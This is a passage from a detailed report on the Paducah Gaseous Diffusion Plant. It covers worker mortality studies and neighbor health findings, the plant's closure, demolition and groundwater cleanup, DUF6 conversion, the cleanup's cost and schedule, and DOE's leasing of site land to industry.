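By May 2009 the program had paid more than $500 million to 4,798 current and former Paducah workers and their survivors, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *U.S. Labor Department pays $500 million to Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant workers* (2009). The average was about $104,000. Nationally, the program had paid more than $25 billion by February 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Champion of Health and Justice* (2024). By August 2026 it had paid compensation in 119,005 of the 258,219 cases filed nationwide, or 46%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2026).

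### What the worker studies found

The main study of deaths among Paducah workers is *Mortality Patterns Among Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Workers* (Chan, Hughes and colleagues, 2010). They identified 6,820 people who had worked at the plant for at least 30 days between September 1952 and December 2003, and analyzed the 6,759 for whom they had enough information. They compared the number of deaths from each cause with that expected in the US population, after allowing for age, sex, race and period. In the table, a ratio above 1 means more deaths than expected. A range that includes 1 means the difference could easily be due to chance.

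| Cause of death | Deaths | Expected | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1,638 | 2,253 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.76 |
| All cancers | 461 | 592 | 0.78 | 0.71–0.85 |
| Lung cancer | 146 | 202 | 0.72 | 0.58–0.89 |
| Lymphatic and blood cancers | 68 | 57 | 1.19 | 0.92–1.51 |
| Non-Hodgkin's lymphoma | 32 | 22 | 1.43 | 0.98–2.01 |
| Leukemia | 24 | 22 | 1.11 | 0.71–1.65 |
| Multiple myeloma | 10 | 10 | 1.02 | 0.49–1.87 |

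The low overall death rate can hide a moderate amount of harm, because people with jobs are healthier on average than the population as a whole, which includes people too ill to work. The rate of lymphatic and blood cancers was high despite this healthy worker effect, but the excess was only about 11 deaths, nearly all from non-Hodgkin's lymphoma.

Chan and colleagues also compared workers with one another, which avoids much of the healthy worker effect. They divided white male workers into four groups by the amount of uranium that urine tests suggested they had absorbed. Death rates from non-Hodgkin's lymphoma in the three more exposed groups were 9.95, 8.85 and 5.74 times the rate in the least exposed group, in order of increasing exposure. But the least exposed group had only one such death, so the ratios are very unreliable. They also fell as exposure rose, when they should have risen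 if uranium were the cause.

The lymphoma deaths among security guards are harder to dismiss. Five guards died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, more than three times the number expected. All five had worked as guards before 1955. Until then, patrols went through every building, and afterward they stayed on the perimeter. This fits a hazard inside the buildings, but five deaths are few, and nobody had measured the guards' early exposures well.

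The results for lung cancer were inconsistent. Men who had worked in the converter shop died of it at twice the rate of other workers, and custodians at 2.6 times the rate. Chemical operators, who had the highest exposure to metals, did not have a higher rate. The researchers had no information on smoking. They examined 92 causes of death and 13 job groups, and with that many comparisons, chance alone will produce some striking results.

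Deaths from Alzheimer's disease were 2.16 times the expected number, a result that chance would rarely produce. Chan and colleagues suggested that lower death rates from cancer and heart disease might explain the excess, because more workers lived long enough to develop Alzheimer's.

The researchers concluded that their findings strengthened the link between low doses of radiation and blood cancers. That conclusion is stronger than the data justify, because the excess could have been due to chance and deaths did not consistently rise with dose. But a study of this size could easily miss a real increase in a rare cancer.

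Yiin, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Mortality in a Combined Cohort of Uranium Enrichment Workers*, tried to solve that problem by combining workers from the three American diffusion plants. They tracked deaths through 2011 among 29,303 people who had worked at the plants for at least a year, 5,390 of them mainly at Paducah. Deaths from non-Hodgkin's lymphoma were only 6% above the expected number, a difference well within the range of chance. The Paducah excess may have been due to chance, or combining the plants may have hidden an effect specific to Paducah.

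The combined study had better estimates of dose. The researchers used more than 600,000 urine tests to calculate how much radiation uranium had delivered to each worker's organs, although they had to fill in results for a third of the workers. They found a statistically significant link between uranium dose and only one disease, multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Workers in the highest dose group died of it at about twice the rate of unexposed workers.

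Yiin and colleagues estimated that the risk of myeloma rose by 292% for each milligray of radiation to the marrow, with a range of 51% to 786%. The average dose from uranium at Paducah was 0.20 milligray, which would raise the risk by 58%, with a range of 10% to 157%. Yet across the three plants, 69 people died of myeloma, when about 70 deaths were expected. An earlier study had found a weak link at Oak Ridge, but it gives the estimate only limited support because more than half of the workers in the combined study came from that plant.

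Neither study provides good evidence on chemicals. The combined study had only rough estimates of exposure to TCE and nickel, based on job histories, and did not estimate exposure to hydrogen fluoride because the records were judged too poor.

### What the health assessment found for neighbors

ATSDR's *Public Health Assessment* (2002) covered people living near the site. It considered contamination in air, water, soil, fish and game, but left out exposures at work. Nobody had tested the wells before 1988, so ATSDR used the speed of the plumes to estimate how long people had been exposed.

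In its clearest finding of past harm, ATSDR (2002) concluded that TCE and lead in four residential wells had been a public health hazard for any child who routinely drank the water. It could not determine whether vinyl chloride, a more potent carcinogen that forms as TCE breaks down, had been a hazard in the groundwater. It also had too little information to judge whether short bursts of uranium and hydrogen fluoride in the air had been hazardous, but found that long-term average levels had been too low to cause concern.

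ATSDR found that exposures since 1990 posed "no apparent public health hazard," meaning that people might encounter contamination but probably not enough to make them ill. The finding for groundwater depended on neighbors using municipal water. ATSDR also warned of an unlikely but urgent danger if a plane crash, a fire during transport or severe weather broke open cylinders of DUF6.

### A private operator, and why the plant closed

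The plant kept running while DOE dealt with the contamination. Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) in 1992 to take over the government's enrichment business. On July 1, 1993, DOE leased the production buildings to USEC, which hired a Martin Marietta company to run them. Another Martin Marietta company managed waste and cleanup for DOE. The government sold USEC to private investors in 1998 but kept ownership of the plant.

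Before the change, the plant had been exempt from outside safety regulation, and DOE had set and enforced its own rules. From 1997, USEC had to meet the standards of the NRC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator of workplace safety.

USEC stopped enrichment at Portsmouth in 2001 and relied on Paducah alone. Paducah used gaseous diffusion, while USEC's European and Russian competitors used centrifuges, which need only a few percent as much electricity. Even at an output of 7.0 million SWU a year, Paducah's power bill of about $500 million would have come to about $71 per SWU, and USEC's competitors avoided almost all of this cost. USEC was developing its own centrifuges but had no commercial plant ready to replace Paducah.

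Demand for enrichment fell after the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, as Japan shut down its reactors and Germany began closing its own. The market then had more enrichment capacity than it needed, and prices dropped. In May 2012 DOE, USEC, TVA and Energy Northwest, a public power agency in Washington State, agreed to keep Paducah running for another year. The plant would re-enrich some of DOE's depleted uranium for use in reactor fuel. The agreement gave USEC a customer for electricity-intensive work that it could not have sold profitably on the open market.

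When the year ended in May 2013, USEC and DOE failed to agree on another extension, and USEC began to shut the cascade down. Commercial enrichment ended that July, according to the Interstate Technology and Regulatory Council (ITRC), which advises on environmental cleanup. USEC went into bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus. In October it returned the leased buildings to DOE, which became responsible for dismantling the plant as well as cleaning up the ground and water around it.

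## 2013 to 2026: demolition, groundwater treatment and a cleanup due to end in 2065

When DOE took the plant back in October 2014, the site had four enormous process buildings full of contaminated equipment, several plumes of polluted groundwater, old burial grounds and tens of thousands of cylinders of DUF6. Twelve years later, crews have stripped the converters from one process building, demolished several smaller buildings and treated about 5.5 billion gallons of groundwater. All four process buildings still stand. DOE has not yet chosen final remedies for the burial grounds or the solvent under C-400, or decided where to put the demolition debris.

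### Emptying the process buildings

Before crews can safely demolish a diffusion plant, they have to prepare it in a stage that DOE calls deactivation. They disconnect the power, drain oils and refrigerant, strip asbestos from the interiors and remove radioactive and hazardous materials. April Ladd, DOE's site lead at Paducah, describes these steps in the site's current cleanup plan, *Transmittal of the D2 Site Management Plan, Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2025).

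Crews also have to find and measure the uranium and technetium-99 left inside the cascade. UF6 that reacted with moist air or bare metal left solid deposits in the equipment. Some of that uranium is enriched, and enough enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, so crews need to know how much uranium a part contains before they move it or cut it open.

The converters, the tanks that held the barrier tubes, are among the biggest items to remove. In February 2026 crews finished cutting up the 497th and last converter from C-333 and turned to C-337, according to *Paducah Achieves Goal to Remove 497 Converters From First Process Building* (2026) in EM Update, DOE's cleanup newsletter. C-333 contained 480 of the plant's 1,760 main stages, or 27%, and the other three main buildings contained 1,280, so most of this work remains.

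DOE wants to reuse or recycle material from the converters. It also expects demolition to go faster and cost less if the buildings are emptied first.

### Demolishing the buildings

DOE began with smaller buildings. It finished demolishing the metals plant (C-340) in September 2013 and the feed plant (C-410 and C-420) in December 2015. It has also demolished two smelters, an incinerator and a lime house. At most of these sites, the concrete slab and the soil under it remain to be cleaned up later.

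The feed plant shows how slowly this work can go. In August 2002, DOE decided to remove the plant's process equipment and piping, and crews finished in December 2013. Tearing down the empty building, which was much smaller than C-333 or C-337, took two more years.

Demolition of the main process buildings can't begin until DOE has a signed record of decision, the document that fixes a remedy under Superfund law. DOE, EPA and Kentucky once expected to make 51 separate remedy decisions for the site. In 2023 DOE proposed merging them, in a strategy called Decision 2029, and the December 2025 plan from Ladd adopts it. One of the merged decisions, a change to the pumping in the Northwest Plume, is already complete. Four remain:

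| Decision | What it covers | When |
|---|---|---|
| Demolition | Everything above ground, including the process buildings and C-400 | By 2029 |
| Soil and buried waste | Slabs, basements, soil, creeks, ditches, lagoons, burial grounds and the pools of solvent at C-400 | By 2029 |
| Waste disposal | A disposal cell at the site, or shipment elsewhere | By 2029 |
| Final sitewide decision | The groundwater plumes, the free-water policy, the ground under the DUF6 plant and any remaining risk | After the other three |

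Fewer decisions mean fewer studies and rounds of review, and crews can clean up neighboring areas together. DOE modeled the approach on its Portsmouth plant, which closed earlier and is 10 to 15 years ahead. Crews there have begun demolishing the second of three process buildings.

The parties have kept to the schedule so far. DOE had until July 6, 2026 to give EPA and Kentucky its study of demolition options. In August, Brian Begley, who oversees the site for EPA, told the Paducah Citizens Advisory Board, which advises DOE, that the review had produced no significant comments so far (minutes in *August 2026 Citizens Advisory Board Meeting Agenda*, 2026). He thought the new strategy could finish the cleanup much sooner and save a lot of money. When the board's chair asked whether speed would add risk, Begley said it should not, and that treating related areas together might even make the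 cleanup more thorough.

Those are a regulator's expectations for a strategy that has not yet produced any of its three main decisions. DOE has kept a separate schedule for C-400 in case the merged decisions stall.

The parties may also take a building or piece of infrastructure off the demolition list if someone has a use for it and DOE can show that it is free of contamination.

### What the groundwater pumps achieve now

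DOE still runs the two pumping systems it built in the 1990s, with newer wells. According to the latest *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Federal Facility Agreement Semiannual Progress Report* (Ladd, 2026), by the end of 2025 the Northwest Plume system had treated 3.04 billion gallons of groundwater and the Northeast Plume system 2.45 billion, for a total of 5.48 billion.

The treatment itself works well. Between July and December 2025, both systems ran more than 99% of the time. Water entering the Northwest Plume plant, C-612, contained an average of 75.5 micrograms of TCE per liter, about 15 times the drinking-water limit of 5, and left with less than 1. Technetium-99 fell from an average of 272 picocuries per liter to 39, though even the untreated water was below the limit of about 900.

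Getting the solvent out of the ground is harder. Pumping and other methods have together removed 8,303 gallons of TCE, a total that may include small amounts of similar chemicals:

| Method | TCE removed (gallons) |
|---|---|
| Pumping the Northwest Plume since 1995 | 4,079 |
| Pumping the Northeast Plume since 1997 | 382 |
| Heating the ground at C-400, including a pilot test | 3,572 |
| Treating soil in place at two other sources | 270 |
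| Total | 8,303 |

By June 2017, crews had treated about four billion gallons of water and removed a total of about 7,500 gallons of TCE, according to WKMS's *'Enough to Build a WWI Battleship'* (2017). They have since treated about 1.5 billion more gallons of water and removed about 800 more gallons of TCE.

Almost none of those 800 gallons came out recently. *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Federal Facility Agreement Semiannual Progress Report* (Ladd, 2025) recorded a total of 8,299 gallons at the end of June 2025. In the next six months, the two systems treated 98.6 million gallons of water and removed about four gallons of TCE.

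The measured concentrations support that figure. The Northwest Plume system treated 52.5 million gallons, or 199 million liters, in those six months. At 75.5 micrograms per liter, that water contained 15 kilograms of TCE, or about 2.7 gallons. The same calculation for the Northeast Plume gives about 0.7 gallons.

The water that C-612 has treated since 1995 contained 4,079 gallons of TCE in total. That averages about 1,950 micrograms per liter, some 26 times the recent level. The concentration has fallen partly because the heating at C-400 and three decades of pumping removed thousands of gallons. But low concentrations at the wells don't prove that little TCE remains, because the wells are some distance from the source. In September 2024 DOE recommended adding one or more wells close to the pools of TCE at C-400, to capture more of it before it spreads. At the end of 2025, the Northwest Plume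 system was still using its two existing wells.

Running both systems cost about $410,000 for the half year, or roughly $100,000 for each gallon of TCE. That is expensive for solvent removal alone, but the pumps also keep contaminated water from moving farther north, so they have to run however little TCE they bring up.

Pumping can also pull contamination to new places. In 2017 DOE started pumping from two new wells near the plant's eastern edge to draw on a more contaminated part of the Northeast Plume. In 2018 TCE and technetium-99 levels in a line of monitoring wells suggested that the groundwater flow or the source had changed. DOE, EPA and Kentucky adjusted the pumping rates, and they still review those monitoring wells every three months.

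### A smaller plume, and why it may last for decades

On DOE's maps, the TCE plume under private land shrank by 72% between 2022 and 2024. In the area where DOE pays for municipal water, groundwater with TCE above the drinking-water limit lay under 137 acres owned by residents and businesses in 2022 and 39 acres in 2024. Another 77 acres of the 2024 plume were under land belonging to the wildlife area or TVA. These figures leave out DOE's own property, where the main sources are, so they can't be compared with the 1,024 acres that investigators mapped for the whole Northwest Plume in the early 1990s.

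The drop is good news for the neighbors, but it probably exaggerates how much TCE is gone. Plume maps are interpretations of samples from scattered wells. Near the edge, where the water is barely above the limit, a fall from 6 to 4 micrograms per liter can take many acres off the map even if very little solvent is gone.

Over decades, TCE has also soaked into layers of clay and silt, where water hardly moves. Now that the water in the gravel is cleaner, the solvent seeps back out of those layers. ITRC describes them as secondary sources that keep releasing TCE long after the original source has gone. Pumps can clean the gravel much faster than the clay, so concentrations may level off or rise again if DOE switches the pumps off. In the long term, DOE is relying partly on natural processes to dilute or break down what is left.

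Until then, the main protection for residents is the ban on using wells. Eight private parcels lie over the current plumes, and their owners have all signed agreements with DOE. Across the water policy area, agreements cover 107 of the 114 parcels with homes or other buildings that people could occupy. DOE's contractor checks every month for falling water bills, which might mean someone has gone back to a well. It also searches state drilling records and inspects the properties from the road and on satellite images. It found no problems in the six months to March 2026.

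TCE vapor can rise from shallow contamination into buildings, where people can breathe it. A 2013 review of the cleanup, which Superfund requires every five years, called for more work on this risk. EPA then put off judging whether the remedy at C-400 was protective. DOE studied vapor at the building, and EPA and Kentucky approved the study in late 2018.

### C-400: the largest source of TCE

Heating the ground at C-400 removed 3,572 gallons of TCE in a few years, nearly as much as the Northwest Plume system has removed in three decades. The pilot test removed 1,900 gallons, more than half of the C-400 total. Full-scale heating removed 535 gallons in a first phase that ended in 2011, and 1,137 gallons between July 2013 and November 2014.

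DOE had divided the second phase in two because heating worked poorly in the deep gravel. It tested steam as an alternative for the gravel, finishing in June 2015. In 2017 DOE, EPA and Kentucky decided to investigate the whole C-400 area and choose one remedy for the building, the soil and the solvent below, rather than treat the deep gravel separately.

The investigation has taken most of the time since then. DOE submitted the results in 2023, and the regulators approved them that December. The parties still suspected a pool of TCE north of the building, so DOE took more samples to locate it. EPA and Kentucky accepted the extra work in the summer of 2025.

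C-400 then became part of Decision 2029. DOE did no work on its final remedy between October 2025 and March 2026 apart from the wider studies, and it scheduled none for the following six months. If the merged decisions fall behind, the reserve schedule takes over:

| Step | Deadline or target |
|---|---|
| Updated study of possible remedies | May 14, 2027 |
| Proposed remedy | Early 2029 |
| Record of decision | Third quarter of 2029 |
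| Start of work | Early 2031 |
| Completion report | End of 2037 |

On that schedule, DOE would finish the cleanup 51 years after a subcontractor found TCE in the ground beside C-400. The 8,303 gallons of solvent removed from the site so far are an unknown share of the total, because nobody knows how much escaped at C-400.

Two smaller sources feed a plume southwest of the plant. In 2015 crews used deep in-place mixing to treat soil at a former oil disposal area and recovered 24 gallons of TCE. At the maintenance building, C-720, they treated one spill in 2022 by stimulating bacteria to break down the solvent. The parties have postponed a decision on a second spill there until they deal with the building.

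### The burial grounds

DOE has removed much of the surface waste. It cleared Drum Mountain and the other scrap piles and dug contaminated sediment out of ditches, including the one that drained C-400. Most of the buried waste is still in the ground.

DOE still has to select a final remedy for C-749, the burial ground for uranium shavings. In 1995 it chose to cover the site with a watertight cap to keep rain from carrying contamination into the groundwater, but in October 1996 the parties agreed not to build the cap. Thirty years later, DOE maintains the existing cover, restricts access and samples the groundwater as an interim arrangement.

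Another burial ground, C-404, is the former holding pond with more than 6 million pounds of uranium in drums. It was never designed as a hazardous waste landfill, and the state permit covers only its care after closure. DOE also has to decide what to do with a burial ground for classified items, an old burn area and two closed landfills, among other sites.

The choice for each burial ground is broadly whether to dig up the waste or leave it and keep water and people away. Digging removes the source of contamination but exposes workers to it and creates more waste to dispose of. Leaving the waste is cheaper at first, but someone has to maintain the cover, monitor the groundwater and restrict use of the land indefinitely. The soil decision due by 2029 will cover all the burial grounds together.

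### Where the debris would go

Demolishing the plant will create large amounts of concrete, steel and contaminated soil. DOE is considering whether to ship all of it to disposal sites elsewhere or to build an engineered disposal cell at Paducah for waste that meets set limits and ship the rest.

EPA and Kentucky approved a study of these options in 2018, after two formal disputes with DOE. The study found that a disposal cell at the site was feasible but did not commit DOE to building one. As of 2026, the parties had not chosen an option.

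DOE is now updating the study with new estimates of the amount of waste, a more detailed design for the cell and draft limits on what could go in it. Crews are drilling and surveying to learn how the ground would support a cell and behave in an earthquake. The parties are also discussing whether to give the cell a legal status that allows adjusted treatment standards for cleanup waste. DOE would have to justify any adjustments.

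A cell would avoid a great deal of truck or rail transport and let demolition proceed without waiting for shipments. But the debris would stay in McCracken County permanently, and the land under the cell could never be used for anything else. Shipping the debris away would keep that land available but put more waste on roads or railways and leave it in another community. DOE is building more cells at Portsmouth for debris from the process buildings there, which makes the same choice likely at Paducah. DOE expects strong public interest and plans frequent meetings before it decides.

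### Turning DUF6 into oxide and acid

Because leaking DUF6 is so hazardous, DOE runs plants at Paducah and Portsmouth that convert it into a stable uranium oxide. The process uses steam and hydrogen. If the product is the common oxide U3O8, the overall reaction is:

3UF6 + 8H2O + H2 → U3O8 + 18HF

A metric ton of DUF6 yields about 800 kilograms of oxide and 340 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride. The products weigh more than a ton because the steam adds oxygen and hydrogen. The plants collect the hydrogen fluoride in water as hydrofluoric acid, and reuse of the acid pays part of their operating costs.

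Converting DUF6 to oxide leaves the amount of uranium unchanged. DOE stores the oxide until it finds a use or a disposal site. Chris Richards, who manages the program, told the Paducah Citizens Advisory Board that DOE had supplied oxide to national laboratories and was discussing further uses with the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The oxide could also be made into metal for armor. None of these uses looks likely to consume the whole stock.

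About 67,000 cylinders of DUF6 accumulated at Paducah, Portsmouth and Oak Ridge. The Paducah conversion plant has four production lines and Portsmouth has three, because Portsmouth has less to convert. In March 2026 the program converted its 10,000th cylinder. The plants have been running since about 2011, so the average rate and the time left work out as follows:

- Cylinders left: 67,000 − 10,000 = 57,000
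- Average rate: 10,000 ÷ 15 years = about 670 a year
- Time left at that rate: 57,000 ÷ 670 = about 85 years

At that pace the two plants would finish around 2111. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since DOE is modifying the plants and plans to raise their output gradually. To finish by 2060, they would have to convert about 1,680 cylinders a year, two and a half times the average so far.

DOE may also give about 32,600 cylinders to two companies that hope to re-enrich DUF6 near the old plant. That would leave 24,400, or about 36 years of work at the average rate. But re-enrichment also produces depleted uranium, which someone will have to deal with.

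### How firm are $17 billion and 2065?

DOE has projected finishing the Paducah cleanup in 2065 at a cost of about $17 billion. The Associated Press reported those figures in July 2026, in a story that West Kentucky Star ran as *Federal government to turn western Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*. The cost includes demolishing buildings, taking apart converters, removing refrigerant and treating groundwater.

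If DOE still had to spend the whole $17 billion, it would need an average of about $436 million a year from 2026 to 2065, or less if the total includes past spending. At the recent rate of about $820,000 a year, running both groundwater systems until 2065 would cost around $32 million before inflation, or 0.2% of the total. The large costs must be for the buildings, soil, waste and site upkeep.

The estimate does not yet reflect a settled plan. Until DOE makes the three decisions due by 2029, it will not know how much waste it must move, how far, or how clean the soil has to be, and any of these could change the total by a large amount. DOE's earlier site plans included the assumptions behind its cost and schedule forecasts for each part of the cleanup. According to Ladd, DOE removed those assumptions from the December 2025 plan until it works out the details of Decision 2029.

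Some of the likely changes would save money. Merging the decisions cuts planning costs, and DOE can copy methods that worked at Portsmouth and Oak Ridge. A disposal cell at the site would probably cost less than shipping waste elsewhere for decades.

Newly regulated chemicals have the opposite effect. PFAS are long-lasting compounds used in products such as firefighting foam, and in 2024 EPA brought two of them under the Superfund law. DOE has been testing for PFAS around the site, including at the old fire training area. Investigators have found 1,4-dioxane, another chemical of growing concern to regulators, in several groundwater samples from C-400. The merged decisions will have to account for both PFAS and 1,4-dioxane, which a treatment system designed for TCE and technetium may not remove.

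The 2065 end date depends heavily on how long DUF6 conversion takes. DOE plans to clean the soil under the conversion plant only after the plant has finished its work and been demolished. The final sitewide decision covers that soil, and DOE cannot close out the Superfund cleanup until it has dealt with everything in that decision. Even if the two companies take all 32,600 cylinders, conversion at the average rate would last until about 2062. DOE would then have three years to demolish the conversion plant, study the ground beneath it, agree on a remedy and carry it out, whereas stripping and demolishing the feed plant alone took 13 years.

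The cleanup can therefore finish in 2065 only if conversion speeds up considerably or private companies take even more of the cylinders. DOE could release parts of the site much sooner, because EPA can remove clean areas from the National Priorities List one at a time. The partners expect to finish building the campus in 2031. DOE may still be demolishing the process buildings then and, on the reserve schedule, would just be starting the final work at C-400.

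## How DOE leases and transfers land on a Superfund site, as tested from 2013 to 2026

Companies can build on parts of the Paducah site decades before DOE finishes the cleanup. The Superfund listing covers all 3,556 acres, but the contamination is uneven. About 83% of the site lies outside the fenced industrial core, and much of that land has been woods and hunting ground since the 1950s. DOE therefore assesses each parcel separately, based on its planned use. Land unsafe for houses with their own wells may be safe for a factory with piped water.

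In August 2025 DOE leased about 100 acres, called Parcel A, to General Matter, an American company that plans to enrich uranium there. DOE has prepared another 188 acres, Parcel 1, for a transfer of ownership to the community. Global Laser Enrichment, which wants to re-enrich DOE's depleted uranium, avoided both the lease and transfer processes by getting adjacent land from the state.

### The laws that apply

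Section 161(g) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives DOE its basic power to sell, lease or give away property, but other laws limit how it can use that power.

The Hall Amendment lets DOE lease land at a site that it is closing or reconfiguring, if DOE controls the land and does not currently need it. EPA (1998) set out the procedure for Superfund sites in a joint policy with DOE. The policy was meant to be temporary, but DOE still followed it in 2025. DOE must determine that the land's condition and the lease terms will keep people and the environment safe, and then ask EPA to agree. If EPA neither agrees nor objects within 60 days, DOE may sign the lease.

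A lease can run for up to 10 years, with options to renew if DOE decides that a longer term serves national security or the public interest. If Congress allows it in a spending law, DOE can use the rent to manage the lease, maintain the property or clean up the site.

Under the policy, DOE can lease a parcel that it is still investigating or cleaning up, as long as DOE and EPA know enough to judge the risk from the planned use. If the groundwater is polluted, for example, the lease can ban wells, and DOE does not have to calculate the risk of drinking the water. If a tenant later wants to use the land differently, EPA can withdraw its agreement.

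When the government transfers ownership of land, Section 120(h) of the Superfund law requires the deed to contain a covenant, or binding promise, that the government has done all the necessary cleanup. The government must also promise to do any further cleanup that proves necessary, and the deed must give it access to the land for that work. EPA can defer the first promise if the state's governor agrees, so that the land can be transferred before the cleanup is finished.

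The law provides a separate process for uncontaminated land. DOE has to search records, interview current or former employees and, where appropriate, take samples. At a Superfund site, EPA must agree that the land is uncontaminated.

A U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) regulation, 10 CFR Part 770, covers transfers of land at defense nuclear sites for economic development. DOE expected to use it as the main way to transfer land at Paducah. It benefits new owners because DOE can offer them an indemnity, a promise to cover claims for harm from hazardous substances that DOE's past activities released.

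The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. A major project can require a long environmental impact statement, but for its Paducah leases DOE has used the shortest form of review, a categorical exclusion. This is a finding that an action belongs to a type that normally has no significant environmental effect, in this case property transfers. An official must also confirm that there are no extraordinary circumstances and that DOE is not splitting up a larger project to avoid a fuller study. Both checks appear on DOE's form *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel B)* (2026), which covers the 785 acres DOE had offered for AI data centers.

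DOE argues that it can use an exclusion because signing a lease does not disturb the land and because DOE completed an environmental assessment of possible industrial use in 2015. But an exclusion for the lease leaves the effects of building and running a plant to later reviews.

### Who pays for old contamination

The main differences between a lease and a transfer of title are:

| | Lease | Transfer of title |
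|---|---|---|
| Owner | DOE | The new owner |
| Length | Up to 10 years, with possible renewals | Permanent |
| What DOE must establish | The land is safe for the planned use under the terms of the lease | All necessary cleanup is done, unless EPA and the governor agree to a deferral |
| Limits on use | Lease terms, which DOE enforces as landlord | Deed restrictions, which also bind later owners |
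| Who cleans up old contamination | DOE | The US government |

Suppose a crew digging foundations on leased land finds PCBs, which the old plant used in its transformers. Under the joint policy, DOE generally pays for the cleanup if the PCBs were there before the lease began. The tenant pays if it or a subtenant released them, and it should have insurance or a bond to cover the cost. DOE can negotiate for a tenant to clean up some of the older contamination, but DOE must still meet its obligations to EPA and the state.

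Both sides need a baseline, a record of the land's condition when the lease starts, to tell old contamination from new. PCBs would be fairly easy to trace to the old plant, because a new factory has little reason to use them. Uranium would be harder to trace at a new enrichment plant, because the tenant would handle the same material in the same chemical form. General Matter therefore has good reason to want a thorough baseline.

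After the government transfers title, it must still do any further cleanup that the old contamination requires, even if someone discovers the contamination years later. An indemnity can also protect the new owner against claims from other people.

These rules settle who cleans up and who pays, but a company could still lose time and money if it had to stop building while DOE investigated. *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a client note from the law firm Perkins Coie, warned developers that DOE was offering its land "as is, where is," meaning in its existing condition.

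### How DOE leased Parcel A

Parcel A is on the south side of the site. It has about 55 acres of mature woodland, a 23-acre power line corridor and a 10-acre concrete yard for DUF6 cylinders. Builders stored soil and gravel on parts of it while constructing the plant in the 1950s.

DOE told EPA and Kentucky about the planned lease on March 20, 2025, and gathered its evidence in a data package. The final version is in the Department of Energy's *Transmittal of the Leasing Data Package for Leasing Parcel A* (2025). DOE reviewed property records, aerial photographs from 1943 to 2022 and earlier surveys of the ground. It also interviewed eight current and former employees and the manager of the wildlife area, none of whom knew of any spills or dumping on the parcel.

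Two places on the parcel once held waste. One stored a drum of rust that workers had brushed off UF6 cylinders. The other held construction debris and soil contaminated by a diesel spill and old underground tanks. Crews removed all the waste, and Kentucky agreed in 2006 and 2007 that neither place needed further action.

EPA commented on radiation risk and the data package in May 2025, and on the lease in June. Kentucky commented on the risk assessment and the lease in June. DOE revised the package in response and edited some pages of the lease to address EPA's comments.

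On June 24 DOE formally asked EPA to agree that the lease was safe, which gave EPA until August 23 to object. DOE completed its NEPA review on July 3 in a short form, published as *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel A)* (2025). DOE and General Matter signed the lease in August, about five months after DOE first told the regulators about it.

General Matter's own site assessments came after the signing. The Department of Energy's *Site Characterization and Environmental Monitoring (Parcel A)* (2025), dated August 28, describes two phases. In Phase I, General Matter reviews records and visits the land without disturbing it. If the results show a need for sampling, Phase II can include tests of soil, groundwater and soil vapor. DOE had therefore judged the parcel safe to lease before General Matter checked whether more sampling was necessary.

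In April 2026 DOE granted another exclusion, for clearing roots and stumps, grading the land and building access routes (Department of Energy, *General Matter, Inc. Site Preparation (Parcel A)*, 2026). The lease, the sampling and the site preparation each had a separate short review. The enrichment plant, the most hazardous part of the project, needs an NRC license, and the lease requires General Matter to do the studies for the NRC's environmental review of it. But DOE's exclusion allows woodland to be cleared without a fuller study, and clearing is hard to undo.

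### What DOE found in the soil and groundwater

DOE relied mainly on samples from earlier projects, about 15 from the top foot of soil and 28 from between 1 and 16 feet down. None contained detectable TCE, neptunium or plutonium. Three of the deeper samples contained PCBs, at up to 0.3 parts per million. DOE estimated that the PCBs would raise the cancer risk of someone who worked outdoors there for many years by less than one in a million.

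Two deeper samples contained 1,040 and 1,700 parts per million of barium, compared with the site's normal level of 170. Both were well below the screening level for workers, about 6,470. Cadmium and silver were also higher than normal in a few samples, but DOE did not expect them to harm workers either.

The normal level of uranium-238 in the site's surface soil is 1.2 picocuries per gram. Three of nine samples were above it. The highest, at 1.57, came from a soil pile just outside the parcel. DOE calculated the cancer risk from the uranium with this formula:

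Added risk = (concentration in soil ÷ screening concentration) × 1 in a million

The screening concentration is the amount that would give a worker one additional chance in a million of developing cancer. For the concentration in soil, DOE used 1.29 picocuries per gram, a deliberately high estimate of the average. The result for a long-term outdoor worker depends heavily on what DOE assumes about the radioactive elements that uranium turns into as it decays:

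| Assumption | Screening concentration (picocuries per gram) | Added cancer risk |
|---|---|---|
| All the decay products are already present at full strength | 0.0783 | 16.5 in a million |
| Only risks that could arise within 1,000 years count | 4.40 | 0.29 in a million |

The Superfund program generally accepts risks of 1 to 100 in a million, while Kentucky aims for no more than 1 in a million. The first result meets the federal standard but misses the state's target. DOE considered the second result more realistic because the risk from uranium would not peak for at least 185,000 years.

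The choice of assumption matters less than it appears from the table, because most of the risk under the first assumption comes from normal soil. Soil with the normal 1.2 picocuries per gram would carry a risk of 15.3 in a million, and the extra uranium adds only about 1 in a million.

Groundwater is also less of a problem here than north of the plant. Parcel A lies south of the Regional Gravel Aquifer, the layer that carries the plumes, and the nearest plume is more than 2,500 feet away. Three of seven samples from a monitoring well beside the parcel contained TCE, at up to 1.26 micrograms per liter, about a quarter of the drinking-water limit. None contained detectable technetium-99.

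The evidence has gaps. All the groundwater measurements in DOE's assessment came from that one well, which draws from a deep formation rather than the shallow gravel directly under the parcel. In 2009 an ice storm kept surveyors out of some of the woods. Radiation from the cylinders also prevented accurate measurement of radioactivity in the soil near the yard. The results support DOE's conclusion that the parcel is suitable for industry, but they do not rule out a small, unsampled patch of contamination.

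### Radiation from the cylinder yard

The largest radiation risk on Parcel A comes from the DUF6 cylinders that DOE still stores there and in neighboring yards. Even intact cylinders give off some radiation. At the most exposed monitoring point on the parcel, they added 1,099 millirem in 2024 to a natural background of 91.5 millirem.

Nobody would stand at that point all year. DOE estimated the dose to an employee who spent 2,000 working hours there:

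1,099 × 2,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = 251 millirem

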